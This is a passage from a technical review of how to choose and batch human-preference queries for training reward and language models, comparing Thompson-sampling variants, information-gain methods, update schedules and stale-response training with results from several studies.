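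1. Calculate how much each candidate query would add to the batch's joint information gain.
2. Put the query that adds most into the batch.
3. Recalculate the gains of the remaining candidates and repeat.

In the Gaussian case with equal noise, the greedy method picks the candidate with the highest remaining variance at each step. Information gain has diminishing returns, meaning a query never adds more to a batch than to a smaller batch inside it. A standard theorem for such quantities guarantees that the greedy batch achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain.

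Binary answers make the exact calculation much harder, because a batch of 32 comparisons has about 4.3 billion possible combinations of answers. An approximation using an ensemble takes less compute. The project can take each member's predicted score gap for each query, calculate the covariances across members, and use them as K in the Gaussian formula, with no retraining within a batch. But once the batch covers every direction in which the members differ, every further query counts as at least partly redundant, even if it tests something the ensemble has missed.

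*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines randomised exploration with this kind of experimental design. Its basic algorithm fits reward weights to past comparisons and draws new weights from a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights. It then trains a policy on the drawn weights and compares a sequence of actions from this policy with one from the previous policy.

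The spread of the normal distribution depends on a matrix V that tracks which feature differences the comparisons have covered. Each comparison changes V in the same way whichever side wins, so a team can plan a batch before any answers arrive. V doesn't account for close comparisons being more informative, so the regret bound includes a factor √κ, where κ depends on the least informative comparison possible. κ is about 22 if score gaps can be as large as 3, and about 4 if all scores are nearly equal.

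For the basic algorithm, which gets an answer every round, the bound is of order √(κd³T), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. A second algorithm updates less often, collects a batch of candidate pairs, and greedily chooses informative ones. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that it performs comparably with far fewer queries. Other projects could also use sampling to generate candidate pairs and experimental design to remove the redundant ones.

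### Rejecting copies and weighing regret

The simplest remedy is to reject a query that is already in the batch and take the next-best option from the same posterior sample. This takes almost no extra computation, but the replacement may be nearly identical to the rejected query.

*Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum* (Fromer, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three candidates whose predicted values are 10, 5 and 0. The first two are very uncertain but almost perfectly correlated, so the first nearly always beats the second. Their chances of being the best of the three are about 84% and 0%, and the third candidate's is about 16%. A batch of two chosen by rejecting exact copies contains the first and second candidates about 58% of the time. The second is almost certainly not the best, and measuring it adds little to what the first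 reveals.

A stricter rule could reject any query too similar to one already in the batch, but the project would have to choose a threshold. If raters are noisy, a strict threshold could also exclude useful repeats. Fromer and colleagues propose a method called qPO, which draws 10,000 posterior samples, counts how often each candidate ranks best, and fills the batch with the candidates that do so most often. In the example, that gives the first and third candidates. They warn that qPO may also fail to produce diverse batches when measurements are very noisy.

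TS-RSR, the method that Ren and Li propose, considers both how good an option looks and how much a batch has yet to reveal about it. It fills each place in the batch as follows:

1. Draw a function from the posterior and record its maximum, f*.
2. For each option, subtract its predicted value from f* to estimate the regret of choosing it.
3. Divide this by the standard deviation that would remain after the queries already in the batch.
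4. Add the option with the lowest ratio to the batch.

Suppose A has a predicted value of 1 and B has 0.2, both with variance 1, and every sampled maximum is 2. The ratios start at 1 for A and 1.8 for B, so the method picks A, which has the lower ratio. With a noise variance of 1, A's ratio rises to 1.41 after one query and 1.73 after two, so the method picks A twice more before switching to B. With a noise variance of 0.01, A's ratio rises to about 10 after one query, so the method switches immediately. As with DPP-TS, noisier answers lead to more repetition.

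The standard deviations depend only on which queries are in the batch, so TS-RSR doesn't need imagined answers. For T batches of m queries, its bound on expected cumulative regret is of order ρ√(Tmγ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ρ plays the same role as the factor for queries awaiting answers in Kandasamy and colleagues' bound. It may grow in proportion to m, but the same kind of initial phase limits it to a constant. The proof therefore does not show that batching increases regret any less for TS-RSR than for plain Thompson sampling.

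### A comparison on molecules

Fromer and colleagues compared several of these methods on two chemical searches, repeating each search ten times. In the first, they searched 39,312 compounds for antibiotics, in ten batches of 50. In the second, they searched about 133,000 small molecules for an extreme electronic property, in 20 batches of 100. Their plain Thompson sampling rejected exact copies.

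| Method | Share of the 197 best antibiotics found | Share of the 14 best molecules found after 10 batches | After 20 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Thompson sampling | 11% | 15% | 93% |
| DPP-TS | 4% | 41% | 94% |
| TS-RSR | 12% | 71% | 100% |
| UCB with imagined answers | 10% | 80% | 100% |

Explicit diversity helped in the second search but not in the first, where DPP-TS did much worse than plain Thompson sampling. A rule that always chose the highest predictions also found 11% of the best antibiotics, so exploration may have had little value there. TS-RSR was never clearly worse than plain Thompson sampling and took about the same computing time, while DPP-TS took more than 50% longer.

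The DPP-TS result is not a fair test of Nava and colleagues' original method, because Fromer and colleagues replaced posterior information gain with the chemical similarity between molecules. Their version therefore tended to keep two similar molecules out of the same batch even after the model had learned a lot about both, which may explain some of the poor result on antibiotics. Even so, the comparison shows that a fixed measure of similarity can be harmful.

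### Spreading a batch of preference queries

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested a method called BAL-PM on comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. Each algorithm in the test chose which labels to reveal from a pool of about 92,000, in batches of 320.

The baseline, BALD, scores each query separately by its information gain and chooses those with the highest scores. It calculates the gains from an ensemble of small networks that share a frozen language model. BALD was no better than random selection on the Reddit data. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct, and one prompt appeared ten times or more in the first batch. Each copy came with a different pair of summaries, but the scores did not account for what the copies had in common.

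BAL-PM adds a bonus for prompts that differ from those already selected:

1. Before labelling starts, run the language model on every prompt and response to get its features, and measure how far each prompt is from its 13th-nearest neighbour.
2. Train the ensemble on the labels collected so far, and calculate each query's separate information gain.
3. Add a bonus that is higher for prompts in sparse regions and lower for prompts with many selected neighbours.
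4. Put the highest-scoring query into the batch, lower the bonus of nearby prompts, and repeat until the batch has 320 queries.
5. Collect the labels and return to step 2.

At the settings Melo and colleagues used, the first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. These adjustments only require counting, so the ensemble needs retraining once per batch instead of 320 times. A full experiment took about a day on one graphics processor, plus the time to calculate the features.

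BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices between Reddit summaries equally well, measured by the probability the model gave to those choices. It needed 68% fewer when models trained on the Reddit data were tested on summaries of news articles. With 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the whole pool. The reduction on Reddit was still 31% to 33% with larger language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

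BAL-PM performed worse when either part of the score was removed. Without the bonus, it became BALD. Replacing information gain with total uncertainty, which includes disagreement among raters, made it perform much worse, probably because it then favoured queries on which people would disagree however many labels the project collected.

Melo and colleagues also tested three methods that added randomness to BALD's choices, and BAL-PM beat all three on both datasets. This is evidence against relying on randomness alone. But none of the three was Thompson sampling, because they randomised scores for separate queries instead of drawing a whole reward model and acting on it.

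The 33% saving may not carry over to projects that use each prompt only once. The Reddit pool had only about 14,000 different prompts, with between six and seven pairs per prompt, so BALD had many chances to select the same prompt again. Asghari and colleagues' setup rules out repeated prompts. BAL-PM could still help there by choosing more varied prompts, but the benefit might be smaller.

BAL-PM's bonus also depends only on the prompts, and its information scores stay fixed within a batch. In the earlier example of 32 prompts that all test a preference for length, it could therefore select all 32 queries and treat them as diverse. Joint information gain would account for the overlap, because the predicted answers would all depend on the same preference.

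### When diversity goes too far

A rule that chooses queries only by how much information they provide can use labels on responses already predicted to be bad. Suppose a good response has a predicted score of 0 with a variance of 0.25, and a garbled one has a predicted score of −3 with a variance of 1. The garbled response has only a 0.4% chance of being better. Yet measuring its score directly, with a noise variance of 1, would provide three times as much information as measuring the good response's score the same way.

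Preference queries partly prevent this, because raters will almost always choose a good response over a garbled one, and a predictable answer provides little information. But a comparison between two garbled responses may be close, so an information-only rule could keep asking raters which of two bad responses is worse. Those labels may improve the reward model's accuracy on bad responses without helping to find better ones. TS-RSR and DPP-TS reduce this risk because their choices also depend on which options could be best.

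In Nava and colleagues' tests, DPP-TS often had higher cumulative regret than plain Thompson sampling because it explored too much at the start. They suggest multiplying K by a number λ between 0 and 1 when calculating the determinant, where 0 gives plain Thompson sampling and 1 gives full DPP-TS. Lower values of λ reduced cumulative regret but made simple regret fall more slowly. In another test, they used DPP-TS for only the first 15 or 24 batches and then switched to plain Thompson sampling. This gave lower simple regret than using plain Thompson sampling throughout, and no higher cumulative regret.

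Starting with diversity and then reducing it makes sense when raters are customers and cumulative regret matters. A project with paid raters could keep the diversity for longer. BAL-PM makes a similar shift without a schedule. As it covers more of the pool, its diversity bonus has less influence and the ensemble's uncertainty has more.

Outliers are a separate problem. Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM could favour nonsensical prompts if the language model scatters them across its feature space. Each would look new, but labelling it might do little to improve the reward model on ordinary requests. A project could filter out such prompts before selection. It could also give some weight to how common each type of request is, so that rare prompts don't take up most of the batch.

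## Language-model experiments on how often to update

Spreading a batch over different questions makes up for some of the answers that haven't arrived. The other remedy is to update more often. In a language-model project, the reward model then learns sooner, and an improved language model writes the next responses for raters to compare. The theory of growing batches mostly assumes fixed arms or features, so only experiments can show how much these effects matter.

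### Four update schedules

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. All four updated both the language model and the reward model, whereas the 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues updated only the reward model. A separate reward model, based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, stood in for the raters. It made each choice at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability.

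With 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, a full run has 3,125 batches.

| Scheme | Model that writes the responses | Choices between updates | Pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial one throughout | All of them | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The latest retrained one | 25,600 | Two random responses |
| Online | The current one | 64 | Two random responses out of sixteen |
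| Online with uncertainty-guided pairs | The current one | 64 | The two out of sixteen on which an ensemble disagrees most |

The offline scheme collects all its choices, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the language model to score well under that reward model. The periodic scheme repeats this every 400 batches, each time restarting from the initial models and training on every choice collected so far. The two online schemes adjust both models slightly after each batch, without restarting.

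Asghari and colleagues note that periodic training works better with shorter periods, but retraining from scratch soon takes too much compute. With 200,000 prompts, retraining every 400 batches means processing about 4.6 times as many batches as a single pass through the data, and retraining after every batch means about 1,560 times as many. Making small adjustments to the existing model instead avoids this repeated processing.

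### What produced the tenfold gain

Asghari and colleagues measured progress by having the trained and initial models each answer 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the simulator chooses the trained model's response, so 50% means no improvement.

The study shows win rates as curves and gives one numerical comparison. With uncertainty-guided pairs, online training needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in data efficiency. The study puts the gains from earlier work on active exploration, which used a narrower range of prompts, at two- to fivefold. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the study in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, periodic and plain online training both beat offline training but did worse than the uncertainty-guided scheme.

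The tenfold figure therefore combines the effects of frequent updates and better pairs, and Asghari and colleagues do not give a separate figure for each. Comparing the two online schemes comes close to isolating the effect of pair selection, because they update equally often and train in much the same way. The guided scheme uses a larger network to turn the reward model's features into a score, but a larger network did not improve the other schemes.

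In one of their examples, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a choice between them reveals almost nothing. The pair with the most disagreement is "positive" and "Neutral", so the rater's choice shows which reading of the comment is better.

The effect of update frequency is harder to isolate because online training also differs from periodic training in other ways. Online training uses the best- and worst-scoring of sixteen responses to train the language model, while periodic training uses random pairs. Online training also makes extra updates on prompts that no rater has seen, using only the reward model's scores, and adds a small constant to the training signal. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between the periodic and online curves.

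Asghari and colleagues tested only one period, so their results don't show how performance changes between 64 and 25,600 choices per update. They also didn't combine guided pairs with rare updates, the arrangement most relevant to a project that sends large batches. If an unchanged ensemble chose 25,600 queries, many would probably be redundant, but this experiment can't show how many.

### The affirmative nudge

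Frequent updates caused the win rates of earlier online algorithms to fall sharply after an initial improvement. Stopping early and keeping a previous version of the model avoids the fall, and a lower learning rate (smaller updates) delays it, but both gave worse results than Asghari and colleagues' solution.

For each pair of responses, the reward model estimates p, the probability that a rater would prefer the first. Training then uses a signal of p − 1/2 for the first response and 1/2 − p for the second. A positive signal makes a response more likely, and a negative signal makes it less likely. If p is 0.7, the first response gets +0.2 and the second gets −0.2.

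The solution, called an affirmative nudge, adds a small positive number ε to every signal. If ε were 0.05, signals of +0.20 and −0.20 would become +0.25 and −0.15, and two equally good responses would each get +0.05 instead of zero. With the nudge, online training no longer collapsed and did not need a lower learning rate.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model. The best version they found did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online scheme.

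### The projection to a million labels

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with guided pairs would match a billion labels offline, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each scheme, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. The curve passes through 50% at n = a and approaches 100% as n grows. A larger b means faster improvement.

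If both curves have this form, the number of offline labels needed to match n guided ones is proportional to n raised to the ratio of the curves' b values. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. Doubling the number of guided labels would then multiply the number of offline labels needed to match them by about 4.5.

The result is sensitive to that ratio. If it were 1.9, the gain at a million labels would be about 340-fold. The tenfold gain was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain is a projection that extends the guided curve to five times the largest number of labels in the experiment, and the offline curve to 5,000 times. It assumes that both curves keep their shape over that range and that neither scheme levels off below a 100% win rate.

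### What real raters would change

The simulator returns each choice immediately, so every batch of 64 is complete before the next begins. Reaching 20,000 choices takes about 313 batches. If 64 people worked at the same time and the slowest took ten minutes per batch, rating would take about 52 hours, plus the time for updates. With weekly batches, as Anthropic and Meta used, 313 updates would take six years.

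The same simulator supplies the training choices and judges the final models, so a model that learned the simulator's quirks would get a higher win rate even if people didn't share those quirks.

The guided scheme ignores overlap between queries, but updates are frequent enough that any redundancy lasts for at most 64 queries. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about redundancy in a batch of thousands.

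Its selection rule is also not Thompson sampling, because it uses only the variance of the ensemble's predicted choice probabilities. If half the members give one response in a pair a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If the predictions for a second pair are 70% and 30%, the variance is 0.04. The rule picks the first pair even if every member considers both responses in it worse than both in the second. Double Thompson sampling would normally compare responses that at least one member ranks first. The tenfold gain supports using an ensemble's uncertainty, but not Thompson sampling in particular.

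### Training on responses from an older model

Research on asynchronous training isolates one problem with infrequent updates, which is stale training data. In an asynchronous system, some processors generate responses while others train the language model. Neither group has to wait for the other, but the model trains on responses generated by an earlier version. Most of these studies use a fixed reward model or an automatic check of the answer, so they measure the effect of stale responses but not the effect of outdated beliefs about what raters prefer.

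In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the size of each round while training models to summarise Reddit posts. In each round, the current model wrote N groups of 512 samples, a fixed reward model scored them, and the language model made N updates before writing more. N ranged from 1 to 64, while the total stayed at 256 updates and about 130,000 samples. With N = 64, there were only four rounds of about 33,000 samples each.

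With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the win rate was highest at N = 1, nearly the same at N = 2, and lower for larger rounds. Stale responses mainly slowed the model's progress and did not change the trade-off between its win rate and how far it had drifted from its starting point.

Online DPO was the only training method tested that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. In online DPO, the language model writes two responses, the reward model picks the better one, and the language model is trained to favour it over the other. A method that trained only on the better of two responses was less robust, so writing two responses does not by itself explain the result. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the direct contrast between a good and a bad response may be the reason.

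Stale responses also did less harm to larger language models. With 410 million parameters, some runs with large rounds ended far from the best result, while with 2.8 billion, even runs with N = 64 came close to it. A larger reward model did not have this effect.

A short lag did no measurable harm. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter chat model on responses that were always one update old. With the language model GPT-4o as judge, it won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same as a model trained on fresh responses, and training took 38% less time. On school maths problems, a smaller model trained with the same lag scored 52.6%, against 52.2% with fresh responses, and training took 129 minutes instead of 218.

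### Refreshing every ten or a hundred updates

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested longer intervals with another eight-billion-parameter model. All the runs below used DPO and were meant to differ only in how often the response-writing model received the latest parameters. The maths scores are accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems. The instruction scores are win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for response length.

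| Updates between refreshes | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 | Not tested | 78.7% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Some refreshing was far better than none, but refreshing after every update brought little or no further benefit. On instructions, an interval of ten scored higher than one of five, so the differences among the short intervals may be due to chance variation between training runs.

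The intervals covered little data. The instruction runs reused 1,000 prompts and went through all of them in 32 updates. Ten updates therefore covered only about 310 prompts, compared with 25,600 in the periodic scheme of Asghari and colleagues. The 100-update interval, which covered the whole set about three times, was unstable.

The reward model in these runs was fixed, so frequent updates could not improve it. When researchers are still learning what raters want, updates also help improve the reward model, a benefit that Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure.

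### Counting updates is not enough

The number of updates between refreshes doesn't show how much the model has changed. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the refresh interval S together with the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. They trained two small Llama models on maths problems with automatically checked answers. Both models gave the same results:

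| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at update 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Every run was stable when the refresh interval S times the learning rate η was 16 × 10⁻⁷ or less, and every run collapsed when it was 32 × 10⁻⁷ or more. A team that doubles the refresh interval will therefore probably need to halve the learning rate.

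Every run that collapsed did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the timing depended only on the learning rate. Lowering the rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and a short trial may look stable when it isn't. To check for this, Song and colleagues trained the larger Llama model for about 1,400 updates with a refresh every 32. It remained stable at a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, although at 1 × 10⁻⁷ it had collapsed after 320 updates.

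*GAC* (2026) reports a different pattern for the same training algorithm. Training with fresh responses was stable, but runs with lags of 8, 16 and 32 collapsed at around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively. Longer lags led to earlier collapse, unlike in Song and colleagues' runs, so their rule for when collapse happens may be specific to their setup. A project would therefore need its own trial runs to find a safe interval.

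Stale responses can lower accuracy even when training does not collapse. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per round of responses on an eight-billion-parameter model. After 1,600 updates, average accuracy was lower with 16 updates per round than with 4 for all three algorithms tested.

Training on stale responses may also leave less varied responses to choose from when selecting queries. *BAPO* (2025) found that the randomness of the model's word choices fell faster when its training responses were more stale. If sixteen candidate responses are nearly identical, even the best selection rule can't find an informative pair among them. Fresh responses do not fully prevent the loss of randomness. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, randomness also fell sharply when the model refreshed after every update, though it fell less in their instruction-following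 runs.

### Making stale responses usable

Some of the damage comes from how training algorithms handle old responses. A common correction weights each response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. As the two models' probabilities diverge, a few of these weights can become very large.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the problem. Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 10 and the others have weights of 1, it falls to 169/103, or about 1.6, so a single response largely determines the update. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adjusts the reward baseline to reduce noise. With these changes, training stayed stable on responses up to 128 updates old.

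*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapses to specific updates from below-average responses. These updates further lowered the probability of words that were already much less likely under the current model than under the older model that generated them. GRPO normally ignores some updates when a word's probability has changed by more than about 20% since it was generated. With very stale responses, this rule discards much of the useful signal. Relaxing it restored fast early learning but let in the updates that destabilised training.

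This could help explain the affirmative nudge, which weakens every negative signal and makes the mildest ones positive. The connection is only a possibility, because the two algorithms differ and Asghari and colleagues' online scheme trains on recent responses.

Older responses may not be a disadvantage with a suitable algorithm. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a simple method designed for older responses that matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and programming. There is therefore no single age at which responses become useless.

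### When the answers come from people

Another approach is to discard responses that are too old. In controlled tests, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) used only responses written at most k updates earlier, and the results suggest that a limit can speed up learning. The paper's method learned better than unfiltered asynchronous training on six maths benchmarks while keeping its speed advantage.

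Discarding a response wastes only computing time when its reward is automatic, but a labelling project would also lose a rater's answer it had paid for. A reward model can still use that answer, because a rater's preference between two responses doesn't depend on how old they are. Old comparisons do become less relevant as the language model changes.

Noukhovitch and colleagues considered the case where rewards arrive slowly, for example because people provide them. They used the spare time to train two or three times on each group of responses. For their two smaller models, this raised the win rate for the same number of samples. But models of every size drifted further from their starting point to reach a given win rate.

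While a project waits for raters, it can also keep training its language model on fresh responses scored by the current reward model. Asghari and colleagues' online scheme does this on a small scale, with one extra batch of 64 prompts for every batch sent to raters. The longer the language model trains without new human feedback, the less its responses resemble those the reward model was trained on, as happened between batches in Nie and colleagues' project. If labels arrive monthly, the reward model's accuracy may therefore limit progress before stale responses do.

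## Whether sampled pairs beat random pairs

However often a project updates its models, it has to choose which pairs to send to raters, whose time costs about the same whether a pair is informative or useless. With paid raters, the aim is low simple regret, which means a good final model. Experiments on language models have given conflicting results on whether Thompson sampling achieves this better than choosing pairs at random. Double Thompson sampling did much better than random choice in 2024, but a version of it did worse in 2026.

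### Top-two Thompson sampling

Ordinary Thompson sampling explores too little when only the final choice counts. If three responses have a 95%, 4% and 1% chance of being the best, it picks the first about 95 times out of 100, even though testing the other two would be a better way to find out whether the first really is the best.

Daniel Russo proposed a remedy, top-two Thompson sampling, in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016):

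1. Draw a set of values from the posterior and call the best arm under it the leader.
2. With a probability of one half, play the leader.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing until a different arm comes out best, and play that challenger.

In the example, this gives the three responses about 50, 40 and 10 plays out of 100.

A preference query shows two responses, so it can include both the leader and the challenger. Double Thompson sampling with redraws includes both unless it reaches its limit on redraws, so the version for language models already has the top-two correction. Wu and Liu's original lacks this correction because it can compare an arm with itself.

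PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning), a 2026 algorithm, extends the idea to tasks with several steps. It keeps a posterior over both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. It draws two samples and computes the best policy under each, and a rater judges which of the two resulting sequences of actions is better. Its bound on simple regret assumes an update after every comparison, so it doesn't cover large batches.

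### The 2024 result

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a pair of responses. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote them, and the simulated rater used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro. That reward model matched about 75% of the human choices in Anthropic's test data.

| Rule | What it needs | Pair it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing | Two random responses |
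| Boltzmann | One reward model | Two random responses, with high scores favoured |
| Infomax | An ensemble | The two whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | An ensemble | The top response under each of two random members |

Boltzmann exploration gives each response a weight of e^(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a response that scores one point higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely to be picked first. The best results came from low temperatures, at which the method almost always picks the top-scoring responses.

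Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate, averaged over five runs. It needed about 3,000 queries to match the results of 30,000 passive ones, and its advantage appeared to grow with the number of queries. It also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, which simply favours high scores and was the best of the tested rules that used a single reward model. This suggests that the ensemble's uncertainty contributed to the better result.

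Infomax used the same kind of ensemble and did very well early on, but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept using queries on responses that earlier answers had already shown to be poor, which double Thompson sampling mostly avoids.

They also followed one prompt through training. The simulator preferred one of the two responses 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's average prediction for that response sometimes fell below 50%, but its range of uncertainty still extended above 50%, and the average later recovered. The Boltzmann model still rated the less preferred response higher after 40,000 queries. One prompt is weak evidence, but it illustrates how tracking uncertainty can help a model correct an early mistake.

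The ensemble had only ten members, and larger ensembles brought little further improvement. That result is for batches of 32, where ten members supply about one model for every three queries. A batch of thousands could need a larger ensemble.

The test only required the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, which is a different task from training a language model on the pairs. Comparisons between leading candidates are especially useful for picking the best response.

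### Training the language model on the pairs

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) updated the language model as well. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using up to 50,000 labels in batches of 128. For each prompt, the current model generated 20 candidate responses. A separate reward model labelled the pairs by always choosing the response it scored higher, so the labels contained none of the disagreement found among human raters.

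The SEA method picks the first response in each pair by Thompson sampling from an ensemble of 20 reward models. The second is the response for which the models' estimates of the first one's chance of winning vary most.

Suppose the first response is A. Half the ensemble gives A a 60% chance of beating response B, and the other half gives it 40%. Against response C, one half gives A a 95% chance and the other gives it 55%. The variance of these estimates is 0.01 for B and 0.04 for C, so SEA compares A with C. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with B, because no member ranks C above A.

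SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online training on random pairs to reach the same win rates. It did better at all three model sizes and with all three training methods tested, though the gain was largest with DPO.

Some of this gain came from how SEA labeled pairs rather than how it chose them. After the first 1,000 labels, SEA also used its own ensemble to label about 30% of the training pairs. A version without these labels still beat random pairs on the one-billion-parameter model, which is better evidence that choosing pairs helped.

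Liu and colleagues then compared three selection rules on that model. During training, double Thompson sampling showed raters the best responses, while choosing the most uncertain pair showed them the worst. SEA's mixed rule produced the best final model, followed by choosing the most uncertain pair, then double Thompson sampling.

They attribute this partly to DPO, which learns from the contrast between the two responses. If both are good, the training signal is weak, and half of it pushes the model away from a good response. The best pair for finding the top response may therefore be a poor training example.

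When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the judge, SEA still did best. The results were noisier, and an earlier active method learned fastest at first but ended up behind random pairs.

### Thirty models and a reversed sample

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew candidates from a much wider pool of thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model wrote one response to every prompt. The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64. Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, acted as the rater, and an ensemble of 20 small networks learned from its choices after each batch.

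After collecting the pairs, they used those from each selection rule to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. They tested both on public benchmarks, so a high score required more than agreement with the model that supplied the labels.

Their "double Thompson sampling" computes a lower and an upper bound for each response's score and draws a number uniformly between them, separately for each response. The method described so far instead draws a whole reward model from the ensemble. Drawing each score separately ignores any link between the scores of different responses.

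Bounding the draws also rules out unlikely winners. Suppose response A has an average score of 1 and B has an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. If draws must fall within one standard deviation of the average, A's lie between 0.6 and 1.4 and B's between −0.4 and 0.4, so B can never win. With independent normal draws, B would win about 4% of the time.

Melikidze and colleagues also tested a reversed version, which takes the best response under one draw and the worst under another. A deterministic rule called DeltaUCB has a similar aim. It picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the gains below are in percentage points over the starting model:

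| Selection rule | Average score, preferred response | Average score, rejected response | Language model gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Reversed sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Double Thompson sampling found strong responses. Its preferred responses averaged 4.86, compared with 4.93 for the best available response to each prompt. But its rejected responses were nearly as good, and training on these pairs gave worse results than training on random ones. The language model also did worse with these pairs on all three other prompt collections tested.

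Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by reversed sampling or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. DeltaUCB is deterministic, so its success suggests that the large gap between the two responses mattered more than the randomness of Thompson sampling. When batches are this small and every query has a different prompt, a deterministic rule is unlikely to send identical queries.

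The evidence that sampled pairs produce better reward models is weaker. Reversed sampling improved the reward model by 31.2 points in the main experiment, compared with 27.8 for random pairs, but by an average of only 27.7 in five repeats. The repeats may have used settings tuned for the language model, which could explain some of the drop. The language model's gain held up better, at 11.4 points.

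Much of the advantage also depends on DPO. With IPO, another way of training on preference pairs, the language model gained 12.3 points from random pairs, 12.8 from double Thompson sampling and 15.8 from reversed sampling. With SimPO, a third method, the gains were 16.6, 10.3 and 18.1 respectively. Scores varied by about 1 to 1.5 points between training runs, so reversed sampling's lead over random pairs under SimPO could be chance.

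The wide range of models in the pool also mattered. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, the gain from reversed sampling with DPO fell to 1.7 points, less than random pairs had achieved with all 30. A pool of five large and five small models gave a gain of 9.0 points. A project whose candidates all come from one strong model may have too few weak responses for this method to work well.

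### Close pairs and distant pairs

The success of pairs with large score gaps seems to conflict with the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the information a choice gives about the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3, so a choice between equally scored responses is more than five times as informative.

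*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) recommends labeling close pairs when the goal is to predict which response wins each pair in a fixed set. Suppose the score gap is probably between 0.5 and 3 for one pair, and between −0.3 and 0.4 for another. The first range is wider, but the winner of that pair is already clear, so another label should go to the second pair.

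These recommendations serve different aims. Close pairs help a reward model locate where preferences switch, while distant pairs give DPO a clearly worse response to move away from. Distant pairs also have more reliable labels. With a gap of 3, about 95% of raters would choose the better response, whereas the label for a tied pair would be random. A project that uses its labels for both purposes may need both kinds of pair.

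### An active method that random selection matched

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested an existing method called Active Preference Learning (APL) against random selection. In both cases, the current language model wrote the candidates, and online DPO trained it on the chosen pairs. APL chooses in two stages:

1. It keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which means that the model gives its own responses low probabilities on average.
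2. From those, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. This is a score that depends on how much more likely training has made each response.

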